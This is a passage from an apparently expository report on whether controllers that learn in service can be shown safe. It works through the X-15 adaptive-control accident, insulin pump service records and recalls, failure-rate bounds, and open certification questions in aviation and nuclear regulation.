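Companies also revise their software. In September 2023, four months after the first clearance, the FDA (2023) cleared the iLet's dosing software again, and its record lists the same 2021 trial. Reusing a trial can be reasonable, because a new one for every small change would delay useful corrections, and a change to a screen or a wireless connection may not affect dosing. But a small change to the learning rule or its limits can greatly affect a few people. If a company raised the maximum dose to help children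 like the two who reached it, average HbA1c would hardly change. The new risk would fall on users whose estimates had climbed that high by mistake, and the original trial has no data on that risk because the old limit capped their doses.

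## Accidents and service records

Accidents and ordinary service can expose failures that engineers did not think to test for. For adaptive flight control, the main case is the loss of the third X-15 rocket plane and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, on 15 November 1967. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Hovakimyan blames a controller that was stable but not robust, while investigators listed more causes.

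### How the X-15 set its gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and a rocket engine took it as high as 354,200 feet. The air at that height is too thin for control surfaces to work, so the pilot also had small thrusters to turn the aircraft. Two of the three X-15s used gains selected by the pilot. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive system made by Honeywell.

The MH-96 converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, and multiplied the difference between that and the actual rate by a gain. To choose the gain, it used the fact that a feedback loop begins to oscillate, at a fairly predictable frequency, when its gain is too high. In simplified form:

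rate of change of gain = c × (allowed oscillation − measured oscillation)

Here c is a constant, and the measured oscillation is the strength of the control signal in a narrow band around the expected frequency. The gain therefore rose until a faint oscillation appeared and stayed at that level, which engineers called the critical gain. The critical gain was high in thin air, where the control surfaces had little effect, and fell as the air thickened. The aircraft could respond in much the same way throughout a flight without a table of settings for each speed and altitude.

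The disadvantage is that the loop always runs with almost no stability margin. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways in which the MH-96's measurement could go wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's own movements could add signals in the measured band, and the system would then lower the gain too far. A large, slow signal could instead saturate the electronics, pushing them to the limit of their range and hiding the small oscillation. The gain would then keep rising past the critical value.

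### The flights before the accident

The adaptive X-15 made 64 flights before the one in which Adams died. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives a largely favourable account of them. Pilots rated the handling about the same as in the other two X-15s for most of a flight, and better in thin air and on re-entry. An X-15 pilot wrote in an appendix that the adaptive system was "vastly superior" in those phases because it steadied the aircraft and left the pilot time to check other instruments.

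The electronics were also reliable. In the 65 flights, only two lasting failures affected performance, and the pilot noticed just one. Technicians found eight other failed components during maintenance. The system had duplicate channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. This kept the aircraft flying well but could leave pilots unaware of a fault.

There had also been earlier warnings. During development, a sharp movement of the stick could drive the gain so low that the thrusters switched off, because the system used the gain to indicate when the pilot needed them. Engineers added a filter and changed the switching rules. On two flights, the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the case NASA describes in detail, the pitch gain was far above its critical value, and a fairly modest pitch command saturated the system. The aircraft used the same two tail surfaces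 for pitch and roll, so a violent pitch demand left no capacity to control roll.

### The last flight

Adams was to fly to about 250,000 feet with a full schedule of experiments. One of them, a moving probe in a wingtip pod, had never run on a high-altitude flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight to the second.

| Time after release (min:s) | What happened | What the adaptive system did |
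|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | The probe's motor began arcing, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft | Lowered its gains in response to the noise |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | Adams rocked the wings for an experiment, banked too far, and the nose began to drift right | Kept switching the automatic thrusters off |
| 2:58 | Adams changed to manual thrusters and apparently misread an instrument | Stayed on, though he was supposed to disengage it |
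| 3:54 | He reported a spin | Raised its gains to the maximum |
| 4:23 | The spin ended with the aircraft diving upside down | Kept the pitch gain too high |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces began to oscillate | Sustained the oscillation |
| 4:47 | The aircraft began to break up | |

The thrusters armed automatically when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and disarmed when it fell to 60%. The electrical noise kept pushing the gain down, so the thrusters were off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. No light or gauge showed Adams that they were off. According to Thompson and Welsh, the thrusters happened to come back on just before each manoeuvre he was due to perform, so the aircraft responded and seemed to be working normally.

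After the peak, at about 266,000 feet, Adams apparently realised that something was wrong and took over the thrusters with a separate stick. He had set his main attitude instrument to the less familiar of its two modes. Barshi and colleagues found that his corrections suited a reading in the normal mode. He turned the aircraft further off course until it was flying sideways, and it began to spin at around 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

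Adams may also have been physically disoriented, though this is less certain. The original accident board considered vertigo possible. In *1960s Rocket Plane Tests May Boost Suborbital Spaceflight Safety*, a researcher named Henwood explains that the acceleration of the climb made X-15 pilots feel that they were going straight up or even over on their backs. The article describes Adams as far more disoriented than the other pilots, and for longer. Barshi and colleagues treat this as speculation, and found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. The misread instrument is enough to explain his wrong corrections, although vertigo might have made the mistake easier to make.

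Adams held the controls against the spin, and the aircraft came out of it at about 120,000 feet. He might still have been able to roll upright and pull out of the dive. But large commands and fast rotation during the spin had hidden the small oscillation that should have lowered the gains. As the air thickened, the control surfaces became more effective and the pitch gain needed to fall. It stayed high, and the tail surfaces began swinging through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. This swinging also saturated the system, which kept the gain from falling. Adams had no effective control in pitch or roll, and the forces tore the aircraft apart.

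### How much of the blame belongs to adaptation

The accident began with equipment unrelated to flight control. Barshi and colleagues blame management for not requiring environmental tests of experimental equipment before installing it. They also blame the ground controllers, who had clear signs of trouble within two and a half minutes of release, including erratic data and two warning lights that Adams reported. They conclude that the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if the controllers had aborted the mission then. Instead, 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin, the controllers told him that he was in "real good shape".

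The adaptive system first turned electrical noise into a loss of thrusters, which helped the aircraft drift off course, and later kept the gain too high for recovery. The second effect was more serious. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the oscillation, which they think Adams would probably have prevented by disengaging the adaptive system when he changed to manual control. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) similarly trace the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight control and instrument failures.

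Thompson and Welsh write that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation even with the adaptive system. They still held that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to cope with such practical limits. They also wrote that the system had worked as designed, but that the design had not allowed for this combination of conditions. In engineering terms, this was a failure of validation rather than verification, which the MH-96 might have passed even on the day it destroyed the aircraft.

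A fixed gain could not have risen during the spin, but this doesn't prove that Adams would have survived in one of the other X-15s. Their instruments were also different, and he would still have had to recover from a steep, inverted dive at several times the speed of sound. A comparison over the whole programme is more useful. The fixed-gain aircraft flew satisfactorily beyond Mach 6, so Thompson and Welsh doubted that the adaptive system's advantages justified its complexity. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* notes that the Space Launch System's controller uses ideas from the X-15's, but the newer version only adjusts the gain of a working fixed controller, within set limits.

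### Would modern adaptive control have saved the aircraft?

The MH-96 had no proof of stability, so Hovakimyan overstates the case in calling it stable. The general theory of stable and robust adaptive control came only after the accident. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used that theory in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) to examine how the instability arose and what a modern design might have done.

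*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, an earlier conference version by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes the method. They built a computer model of the aircraft, reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions, and used an ordinary PID controller in place of the pilot. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the run.

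With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off heading, paused at about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, with the adaptive gain oscillating. This resembles the real flight, but the model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

The modern controller combined fixed gains for ten points along the planned flight with an adaptive correction whose settings had an upper limit. When a control surface saturates, meaning it reaches its limit and can't move further, some of the tracking error comes from that limit rather than from a wrong gain. The controller calculated that part of the error and subtracted it before adapting. With the same 80% loss, it completed the flight almost as well as with a healthy aircraft, although the control surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits.

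The conference paper concludes that with such a controller the whole X-15 programme would have flown "without a single exception", a much stronger claim than the simulation can support. The accident findings describe noise that made the gain changer respond wrongly and disarmed the thrusters, not a tail surface that lost most of its effect. The simulated aircraft had an engine and control surfaces but no thrusters, and its substitute pilot could not misread an instrument. The new system also differed from the MH-96 in its fixed part, which used more measurements and corrected for accumulated error. Since the paper doesn't report a run with that fixed part alone, it can't show how much of the improvement came from adaptation.

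The reanalysis better supports the narrower claim that saturation caused the MH-96 to adapt incorrectly, and that designers can now stop an adaptive controller from learning from it. This removes one known cause of failure, but it would not have stopped the probe from arcing or alerted Adams that his thrusters were off.

### Insulin pumps in everyday use

Automated insulin pumps have a far larger service record than any adaptive aircraft. Many upload their data to the manufacturer, which can analyse the results of ordinary use. Insulet has published data on almost 70,000 people with type 1 diabetes who used its Omnipod 5, and Medtronic on more than 100,000 users of its MiniMed 780G. Both systems adapt in service, at least partially, because they use recent insulin totals to revise their estimate of how much the user needs. The Omnipod does this at each change of its disposable pump, and the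 MiniMed does it daily.

Omnipod users who chose the lowest glucose target spent on average about 69% of the time in the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL and only about 1% below it. MiniMed users averaged about 72% in range. In a smaller dataset on Control-IQ, which relies on settings the user enters, time in range rose from about 64% to 74% after people began using it. These figures suggest that the benefits seen in trials carry over to daily life, but they don't show that adaptation produces those benefits.

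Service records are weaker evidence about rare harm. A glucose record may show a reading of 40 mg/dL, but not whether the person ate some sugar and recovered or woke up in hospital. People who stop using a pump because it frightened them also stop sending data, so long-term averages increasingly reflect the people it suits. Without a randomised comparison, nobody can tell how the same people would have done on another device.

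Regulators rely more on adverse-event reports and recalls for evidence of serious harm. In the United States, a recall can be a software update or a warning and does not always require users to return the device. Several recalls between 2023 and 2025 involved equipment used for automated insulin delivery.

| Part at fault | Product and year | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Omnipod 5 app for Android, 2023 | The app ignored a decimal point typed first, so a dose entered as .5 became 5 units |
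| Phone app | Tandem's iPhone app, 2024 | The app repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the pump's battery |
| Alerts | Dexcom glucose receivers, 2025 | The speaker could fail to sound an alarm |
| Pump | Tandem's t:slim X2, 2025 | A speaker fault could stop insulin delivery |
| Sensor | Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus, 2025 | Some sensors gave falsely low readings |

None of these faults was in a learning rule, and all of them could also harm someone using a fixed controller. By April 2024, the FDA had received 224 reports of injuries linked to Tandem's iPhone app and no reports of deaths. When Abbott announced its sensor problem, it had received 736 reports of severe harm worldwide and seven reports of deaths that might be connected. Abbott's figures include people who read the sensor themselves and injected their insulin, so they don't measure the risk of automated pumps.

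A fault elsewhere in the system can lead an adaptive controller to a wrong setting. If a glucose sensor reads too low for several days, an insulin pump gives less insulin, and a controller that learns from recent doses may lower its estimate of how much the user needs. The estimate can stay too low for a while after the user replaces the sensor. A blocked tube might cause the opposite error, because glucose stays high however much insulin the controller has recorded as delivered. In the X-15, similarly, the electrical fault did most of its damage through its effect on the controller's gains.

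Faults in the adaptive algorithm are also harder to recognise in a report than a drained battery, which leaves evidence that a technician can find. If a pump learned too high a dose and its user had a seizure, the pump may still pass every hardware test, and the report may attribute the seizure to exercise or a meal the user forgot to announce. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the sensor readings, the doses and the history of the learned settings. A short description from the patient or a clinic can't replace that record, so the scarcity of reports that attribute harm to an algorithm is weak evidence that algorithms seldom go wrong.

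### Why reports do not give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, and adverse event databases don't reliably give either number. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but they can only report events they hear about, and reporting is voluntary for patients and doctors. Some events appear more than once, and a report doesn't establish that the device was the cause.

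Comparing the safety of two insulin pumps from accident reports requires knowing how many people use each pump and what share of events they report. In an invented example, pump A has 50 reports of severe low glucose in a year among 100,000 users, and pump B has 10 among 10,000 users. The reported rates are 0.5 and 1 per 1,000 users, so B's rate is twice as high even though it has fewer reports. If A's users report half of all such events and B's users report only a tenth, each pump had 100 events, and the true rates are 1 and 10 per 1,000 users. In practice, the reporting shares are usually unknown, and they can change after a recall makes the news.

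Reports are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A few similar reports may be enough to identify a dropped decimal point, even if nobody can estimate how often it happened.

### What service without failures proves

Suppose that a device fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that failures are independent of one another. The chance of no failures in n hours is:

P = e^(−λn)

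The 95% upper bound is the failure rate λ at which the probability P of a clean record over n hours is only 5%. Setting P to 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n per hour. A million hours without a failure therefore supports a claim that the rate is at most about 3 failures per million hours, but not that it is zero.

Aviation regulators commonly expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure for a device from service records alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure across all units, or some 340,000 device-years. With 100,000 pumps in constant use, this would take almost three and a half years.

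The X-15 shows how little a short safety record can prove. After 64 flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the risk of loss was still about 4.6% per flight. If the true risk had been 1 in 65, the aircraft would have had a 37% chance of completing those flights safely. Flights lasted about 12 minutes on average after release, so the adaptive system flew for about 13 hours in total.

The formula also assumes that someone notices and reports every failure. If only one failure in ten is reported, the upper bound from a record with no failures is ten times higher, or 30/n. The reported share may be even lower when an insulin pump silently learns a poor setting.

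Total operating hours do not show how long each adaptive controller has been learning. A hundred thousand pumps used for a month provide about the same number of hours as 8,300 pumps used for a year, but no pump in the first group has had more than a month to learn. If parameter drift takes two years to become dangerous, the danger will not appear in either group. A useful record would report total hours and also break down failures by how long each device had been learning and how far its settings had moved.

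The same problem arises when a company changes the controller. If version 1 ran for 3 million hours and version 2 has run for 100,000, both without a failure, the combined hours support an upper bound of about 1 failure per million hours. The hours from version 2 alone support a weaker bound of 30 per million. The company can count the earlier hours only if it can show that the change doesn't affect the failures in question. That may be easy for a new screen colour but is much harder for a new learning rate, which could take every pump to settings that version 1 never reached.

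Changes around the controller also matter. The adaptive X-15's 64 earlier flights provided experience with the MH-96, but none had exposed it to this probe arcing at high altitude.

### The thin record for weapons and reactors

Outsiders can't do even this calculation for most military systems. Boeing put an adaptive autopilot into production for guided bombs, but the public record doesn't give the number of bombs dropped, the number of failures and the software version together. Thompson and Welsh mentioned that operational aircraft were already flying with adaptive controls around 1970, but didn't give their flight hours or failures.

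Armed forces keep good results secret and may also keep the findings of failure investigations secret, so this lack of public reports is evidence of neither safety nor hidden accidents. Officials with access to the full record may have sound reasons for confidence, but nobody else can calculate a bound without a value for n.

Adaptive control has a thin service record in reactors, mainly because it has seldom been used there. In the Purdue test, the controller moved a single auxiliary rod, and it isn't clear whether it was learning at the time. Power reactors have run for many thousands of reactor-years, but overwhelmingly with fixed controllers and human operators. Those years are good evidence about the equipment and procedures used, but they can't be counted as failure-free hours for adaptive controllers.

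## Expert reviews: the safety questions on record

Service records can't yet show how often a controller that learns in use will fail, so the agencies that may have to approve one have asked experts what could go wrong. NASA, avionics companies, nuclear regulators and university researchers have all written reviews of the possible failures.

A review records expert judgement, not failure rates. Experts can identify a hazard long before it causes an accident, so a long list of open questions doesn't show that adaptive controllers fail often. The five "certification gaps" that Nguyen presented in 2018 are the ones Jacklin set out ten years earlier, and Wilkinson and colleagues also drew on Jacklin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Some military reviews are not open to outsiders. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a 2006 Air Force Research Laboratory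 report on verifying adaptive control, and another report for the same laboratory whose distribution is restricted.

Seven questions recur. Some apply equally to a frozen controller, which learned before release and no longer changes.

| Question | Does a frozen learned controller raise it too? | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How can engineers specify the required behaviour? | Partly | Answered for limits on the controller, not for unforeseen damage |
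| What does test coverage mean? | Yes for inputs, no for settings learned in use | Open |
| Will adaptation be fast enough? | No | Answered only for well-understood plants |
| Is the controller learning from the plant or from bad data? | It can act on bad data but can't learn from it in use | Partly answered |
| What replaces stability margins? | In a milder form | Open, except for simple designs |
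| Can a person understand the system and take over? | Yes, but adaptation makes it harder | Under study |
| How do engineers test rare events and make failure safe? | Yes | Open where no fixed controller can take over |

### How can engineers specify behaviour that is meant to change?

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. RTCA, an industry association, published it in 2011. The FAA also accepts other ways of showing that software is safe. Writing about the previous edition, DO-178B, Jacklin noted that nobody had defined them, so developers generally treated the standard as compulsory.

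Developers who follow DO-178C work down from the aircraft to the code:

1. They turn what the system must do into high-level software requirements.
2. They break these into low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from.
3. They write the source code and compile it.
4. They check that each level carries out everything in the level above and adds nothing unintended.
5. They test the finished program against both sets of requirements, and measure how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code.

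Suppose an autopilot has to reach the roll rate a pilot commands within one second. In a fixed autopilot, an engineer can trace that requirement to a gain and the line of code that uses it. In an adaptive one, the corresponding line might add a multiple of e × x to the gain, as in the worked example on proofs. Whether the aircraft responds in time then depends on the aircraft and on everything the controller has learned so far. Stability is a property of the whole loop, so an engineer can't trace it to a single line. In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues reported that it was hard to ensure that stability is preserved as developers break the requirements down, and hard to show that the software does nothing unintended.

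Jacklin had earlier summarised DO-178B as 25 items and judged six of them harder to satisfy for adaptive software: the performance requirements, software requirements, verification plan, test cases, certification plan and software life-cycle records. The other 19, such as coding standards and problem reports, were no harder. Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every item. Jacklin replied that a developer could write all the documents, but that DO-178B provided no way to measure whether they were good enough. The engineers and officials who had to judge them had no approved adaptive system to compare them with.

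The most useful answer so far is to specify limits and properties instead of exact responses. For an example adaptive flight controller, Wilkinson and colleagues wanted every learned setting to stay within a range that guarantees stability, and the tracking error to settle close to zero. They also wanted rules for when adaptation may begin and what happens if a setting leaves its range. An engineer can check a requirement like "k stays between 5 and 20", from the worked example, without knowing which flights the aircraft will make. Wilkinson and colleagues thought this approach would fit within the existing regulations, using DO-178C's supplements on mathematical proof and computer models, but they warned that some of the analysis tools needed did not exist.

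These limits don't settle which kinds of damage the controller has to handle. Nguyen pointed out that DO-178C calls for correct and complete requirements, and asked what a complete set would be for a controller that may face gusts, structural limits, failing actuators, electrical glitches and an unpredictable pilot. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a safety case succeeds only if the system operates in conditions similar to those its designers considered. But the best argument for adaptive control is that it might cope with conditions they didn't consider. A developer can promise less, for instance that the aircraft will stay controllable after losing up to half of its elevator force, but a robust fixed controller might achieve that too.

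This problem is easier in medicine, because doctors can specify a result without specifying the settings that produce it. An insulin pump should keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and avoid dangerous lows, whatever it has learned about its user. The armed forces can accept more risk. The National Academies note that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft may be different in military use, and Jacklin thought some failures might be acceptable over restricted airspace. Accepting more risk may make approval easier without making the specification more complete.

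### What does test coverage mean when the controller has a history?

For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires a measure called modified condition/decision coverage. If a program sounds an alarm when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is flying slowly, testers need at least three cases: both conditions true, only the gear condition true, and only the speed condition true. These cases show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

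The line of code that updates an adaptive gain may contain no conditions, so it can count as fully covered after a single test, even if the gain has taken only a few of the values it could reach in service. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that existing coverage measures can't show how completely testers have explored the learned settings. They called for a new measure, and for a way to sort the settings into a manageable number of groups so that one test could represent each group. They wrote that neither was known.

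Grouping is easy in the worked example, which has one learned setting. The plant runs away below k = 3, disturbances die away between 3 and 28.9, and the loop oscillates with growing amplitude above 28.9. Testers could try a few values in each group and several near the boundaries. But the F-15's first neural network had 23 weights. Testing every combination of one high and one low value for each weight would take 2²³ tests, or about 8.4 million. At one second of computing per test, they would take 97 days and could still miss a dangerous value in the middle of a range.

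Testers may be able to cover the states a controller can reach instead of repeating every possible flight history. Wilkinson and colleagues noted that their example controller is deterministic if engineers know its complete starting state, including its learned settings. Two controllers that reach the same state by different routes will behave identically from then on, given the same inputs. Testers still have to know which states are reachable, which depends on what the aircraft may encounter.

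Even after choosing a starting state, a tester has to know the correct result. Wilkinson and colleagues proposed calculating it from a mathematical model. The test shows whether the program agrees with the model, but both may misrepresent how the aircraft behaves.

Coverage was still a problem nine years later, when *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), listed a lack of adequate coverage measures among the limits of testing AI. It also said that large systems are very difficult to verify formally. Faster proof tools would help with verification, but engineers would still have to decide which states and properties to check.

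Testers can't try every sensor reading on a frozen network, whose learning is switched off, but they can test the same network that will go into service. For such networks, Wilkinson and colleagues recommended independent test data and proof that learning can't accidentally switch back on. A controller that adapts in service needs the same input testing, plus further tests for each group of settings it might learn.

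Medical researchers face the same problem when they retrain software on data from new patients. The NSF workshop called for statistical methods that would allow retraining as data arrive while keeping the evaluation rigorous. It also warned that each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data.

### Will adaptation be fast enough?

One F-15 pilot noticed better handling only after about half a minute of formation flying, and a badly damaged aircraft might not have that long.

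Wilkinson and colleagues asked in 2016 whether the learning process would find the best possible solution before safety suffered. That standard is stricter than safety requires, since a controller can track well with the wrong gain, as the worked example showed. The first concern is whether the aircraft stays within safe limits while the controller learns. Whether the settings ever become correct also matters, because it affects how the controller will respond to the next disturbance.

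After an aircraft is damaged, an adaptive controller may have only seconds to correct itself. Suppose the damage makes a gain wrong by 50%, the aircraft becomes safe once the error falls to 5%, and the error shrinks exponentially. This tenfold reduction takes 2.3 time constants, where one time constant is the time the error takes to fall to about 37% of its earlier size. If the pilot has four seconds, the time constant can be no longer than about 1.7 seconds. A controller that relies on so little past data would give a lot of weight to a passing gust, and adapting that fast might also cause oscillations.

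In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues recommended designs with proven stability and convergence, such as L1 adaptive control. Nguyen wrote in 2018 that no formal method could verify that a controller's settings would reach the correct solution within a given time. These views conflict less than they seem to, because L1 theory can guarantee a limit on the tracking error during learning, if the designer knows the limits of the uncertainty, without showing that every learned setting becomes correct. That guarantee may be enough for a well-understood aircraft, but it helps less with damage of unknown size, because nobody knows what limits to use in the proof.

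The example controller in the FAA/NASA study reduces the delay by learning in the background. It uses the new settings only after a trigger, such as a pilot command or a signal from the aircraft's health-monitoring system. Wilkinson and colleagues suggested that learning beforehand would avoid having to shake the aircraft deliberately to get useful data. This works well for gradual wear. But after sudden damage, what the controller has learned applies to an intact aircraft, so it has to start learning again when it has the least time to do so.

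An insulin pump can usually take days to learn, as long as its dose limits protect the user in the meantime. It can't take that long if the user switches to insulin that is twice as strong without resetting the pump. DARPA made learning speed a key measure for its military vehicles, so it treated whether a controller learns fast enough as a matter for testing. A controller whose learning is frozen before release avoids this problem in service, but it can't correct itself if the plant changes beyond what its training covered.

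### Is the controller learning from the plant, or from bad data?

A controller may learn least reliably when it is performing well. Jacklin explained in 2008 that when the controls need only tiny changes, a program that estimates how the aircraft responds to them may relate them to sensor noise instead.

Suppose an aircraft turns 2 degrees per second faster for each extra degree of control movement, and its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 degrees per second. If the control moves 5 degrees, the sensor shows a change of between 9.5 and 10.5 degrees per second, and the controller estimates an effect of 1.9 to 2.1 per degree. If the control moves only 0.1 degrees, the true change is 0.2, but the sensor could show anything from −0.3 to 0.7, so the estimate could be anywhere from −3 to 7. A negative estimate would wrongly imply that the control works backwards. Averaging many readings narrows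 the range if the noise is random, but it doesn't correct a sensor that is always wrong in the same direction.

Jacklin warned that the usual remedies, such as a dead zone that switches learning off when the error is small, are hard to verify by analysis. The F-15's dead zone, for example, blocked a correction the aircraft needed. Wilkinson and colleagues suggested updating the settings only when the data contain enough useful information.

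A failed sensor is harder to deal with than noise. Suppose that a command u has an effect b on the plant and the sensor multiplies the true result by c, so that the reading is:

y = c × b × u

The controller can calculate only the product c × b from u and y. If y falls by 20%, the plant may have become less responsive or the sensor may be reading low. More data from the same sensor can't separate the two explanations, but a second, independent sensor can. This supports DARPA's plan to compare many sensors on a damaged vehicle. A pump with one glucose sensor lacks that protection unless the user also takes a finger-prick reading.

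Nguyen's list of requirements for adaptive flight control included handling bad data, such as sensor noise and electrical glitches. Electrical noise had already misled the adaptive system in the X-15 accident of 1967. Engineers now have good methods for particular faults they expect, but no general way to recognise bad data. The underlying limit, which the NSF workshop identified in 2025, is that a program monitoring a controller in use doesn't have the true answer to check the controller against.

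Bad sensor data can cause errors in both frozen and adaptive controllers. A frozen controller should recover once a technician repairs the sensor, but with an adaptive controller, someone may also have to reset or check what it learned.

### What replaces the stability margin?

For a fixed controller, engineers can usually calculate how much the gain or the loop delay could increase before control becomes unstable. These margins allow for errors in the model and give the customer, the designer and the inspector a number to agree on.

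Nguyen considered the lack of a practical equivalent perhaps one of the biggest barriers to adaptive control. A Lyapunov proof can show that signals stay bounded, but the standard theory doesn't give the distance to instability. In the worked example with its constant push and two lags, the stability limit is k = 28.9. Freezing k at a given moment gives a margin, but the margin keeps changing:

| Time (seconds) | Gain k | Factor by which the gain could still rise |
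|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 23.8 | 1.2 |

A margin of a factor of 2 is a common requirement. The controller would meet it after ten seconds and fail it after a hundred, although nothing in the plant has changed. A useful margin would have to account for how far and how fast the controller's settings can move.

In 2009, NASA researchers proposed measures of stability margin, behaviour during a change, remaining error and how heavily the controller uses its actuators. In 2018, Nguyen wrote that such measures still needed validation in simulations and flight tests, and that some theoretical limits were too cautious to be practical. In the worked example, if a method could guarantee stability only up to k = 8, the designer would lose most of the usable range. Nguyen also noted that academic theorists and flight control engineers had different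 interests, which may partly explain why many proofs have led to few usable design rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues pointed out that US airworthiness rules for large aircraft define stability mainly by behaviour that a flight test can show, such as how quickly an oscillation dies away, and don't set gain or phase margins. An applicant could therefore demonstrate good damping on an adaptive aircraft without inventing a new margin. But each demonstration applies only to the settings the controller has learned by the time of the test.

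For the Space Launch System, NASA found a workable substitute for the ordinary gain margin by using a simple design with one adjustable gain per axis and calculating how much variation the rocket could tolerate. Engineers can also calculate margins for a neural network that has stopped changing, but only around one flight condition at a time, and the network may respond differently elsewhere. Nothing as widely accepted as the gain margin appears to exist for a network that keeps changing.

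### Can a person understand the system and take over?

Adaptation can hide the problem it is correcting. If a damaged wing keeps pulling an aircraft to the left, the controller may hold it level with a steady four degrees of aileron. If the pilot switches adaptation off, the aircraft could lose those four degrees at once and start to roll. Wilkinson and colleagues proposed fading between the adaptive and non-adaptive controllers. A ten-second fade would remove the correction at 0.4 degrees per second, which gives the pilot time to react, but the pilot would still have to keep the aircraft level by hand afterwards.

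Nguyen cited landing accidents involving the Predator B drone and pilot-induced oscillations on NASA's F-15 as evidence that delayed responses and poor awareness can make people interact badly with automatic systems. The F-15 is the better example for adaptive control because its network was changing while the pilot flew. A drone's delayed responses and restricted view can cause trouble even if its controller never learns.

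The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied the same issue for reactors. It commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to look for gaps in its rules on AI, and published the study in October 2024. The institute examined NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules, and found possible gaps in 71 guides. As Nuclear Engineering International reports, it sorted them into eight categories:

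- actions that the guides assume a person will carry out
- special calculations
- tests before a plant starts operating
- conditions fit for people in the control room
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for safety-related uses
- support for radiation safety
- training and human factors

The category for periodic testing, monitoring and reporting contained the most guides. The main conflicts arise where an AI system might take an action that a person is expected to take under the rules. The institute also asked whether AI systems should have switches for handing control to operators, and whether operators should still train for tasks that the software normally performs.

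The study behind the figure of 71 covered AI in general, including language models that might write radiation safety reports, so the figure isn't a count of dangers from adaptive reactors. The NRC said in November 2026 that its framework was generally sufficient, though some areas might need clearer guidance. The rules therefore leave room for AI, but that doesn't mean there is enough evidence to approve a particular controller. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC data scientist Matt Dennis similarly considered the regulations fairly flexible, but said that verifying whether people can explain and interpret an AI system was "more nuanced".

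On 1 May 2026 the NRC published a research letter on autonomous reactors and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The letter defines autonomy and discusses its implications for operators and the guidance NRC reviewers will need. Two NRC psychologists describe the work in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026). They warn that operators who seldom intervene can lose awareness and skill, and then face a sudden rise in workload when something goes wrong. Operators may also trust the automation too much or too little.

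They distinguish designs in which people may have to handle unexpected events from those in which people can do little more than shut the reactor down. The operator's job is much easier in the second kind, because stopping the reactor doesn't require knowing what the controller has learned. But this approach works only if stopping is safe, which it may not be for an aircraft or a spacecraft's reactor.

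The letter mostly defines the problem and does less to solve it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, a companion study with the NRC, leaves the question of whether existing guidance is adequate to possible later reports. In late August, the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) still gave no publication date for a related letter on how to divide tasks between people and machines. Morrow and Hughes Green describe that research as continuing.

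"Adaptive automation", which the NRC has also studied, might keep operators more involved by changing how much work the machine does according to their workload or performance. But it also gives them another change to keep track of. The name is easily confused with adaptive control, but in adaptive automation the machine doesn't necessarily learn anything about the reactor.

The NSF workshop stressed that clinicians also need to understand a device's decisions. A clinician taking over from an insulin pump would want to know the current dose, how the pump's estimate had changed and which readings had changed it. For damaged military vehicles, DARPA wanted the controller to show the operator what the vehicle could still do safely. In an emergency, that is probably more useful than a list of learned weights, but it depends on the controller's estimate of the damage.

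People also have trouble taking over from ordinary automation and frozen networks. Adaptation makes this harder because their training and experience may be with an earlier version of the controller.

### How can engineers test rare events, and what happens when adaptation fails?

If a dangerous combination of events occurs once in a million random simulations, testers need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. They can save time by simulating unlikely faults on purpose, but only the faults they think of. Nguyen noted that no standard set of simulations existed for comparing adaptive controllers, so an aviation authority had no agreed way to judge whether a developer had chosen hard enough cases.

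The Southwest Research Institute recommended that the NRC develop guidance on systematic tests that cover rare events and on building fail-safe design into safety systems. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary, such a system should recognise inputs very different from its training data, detect abnormal outputs, and correct them or stop them from spreading.

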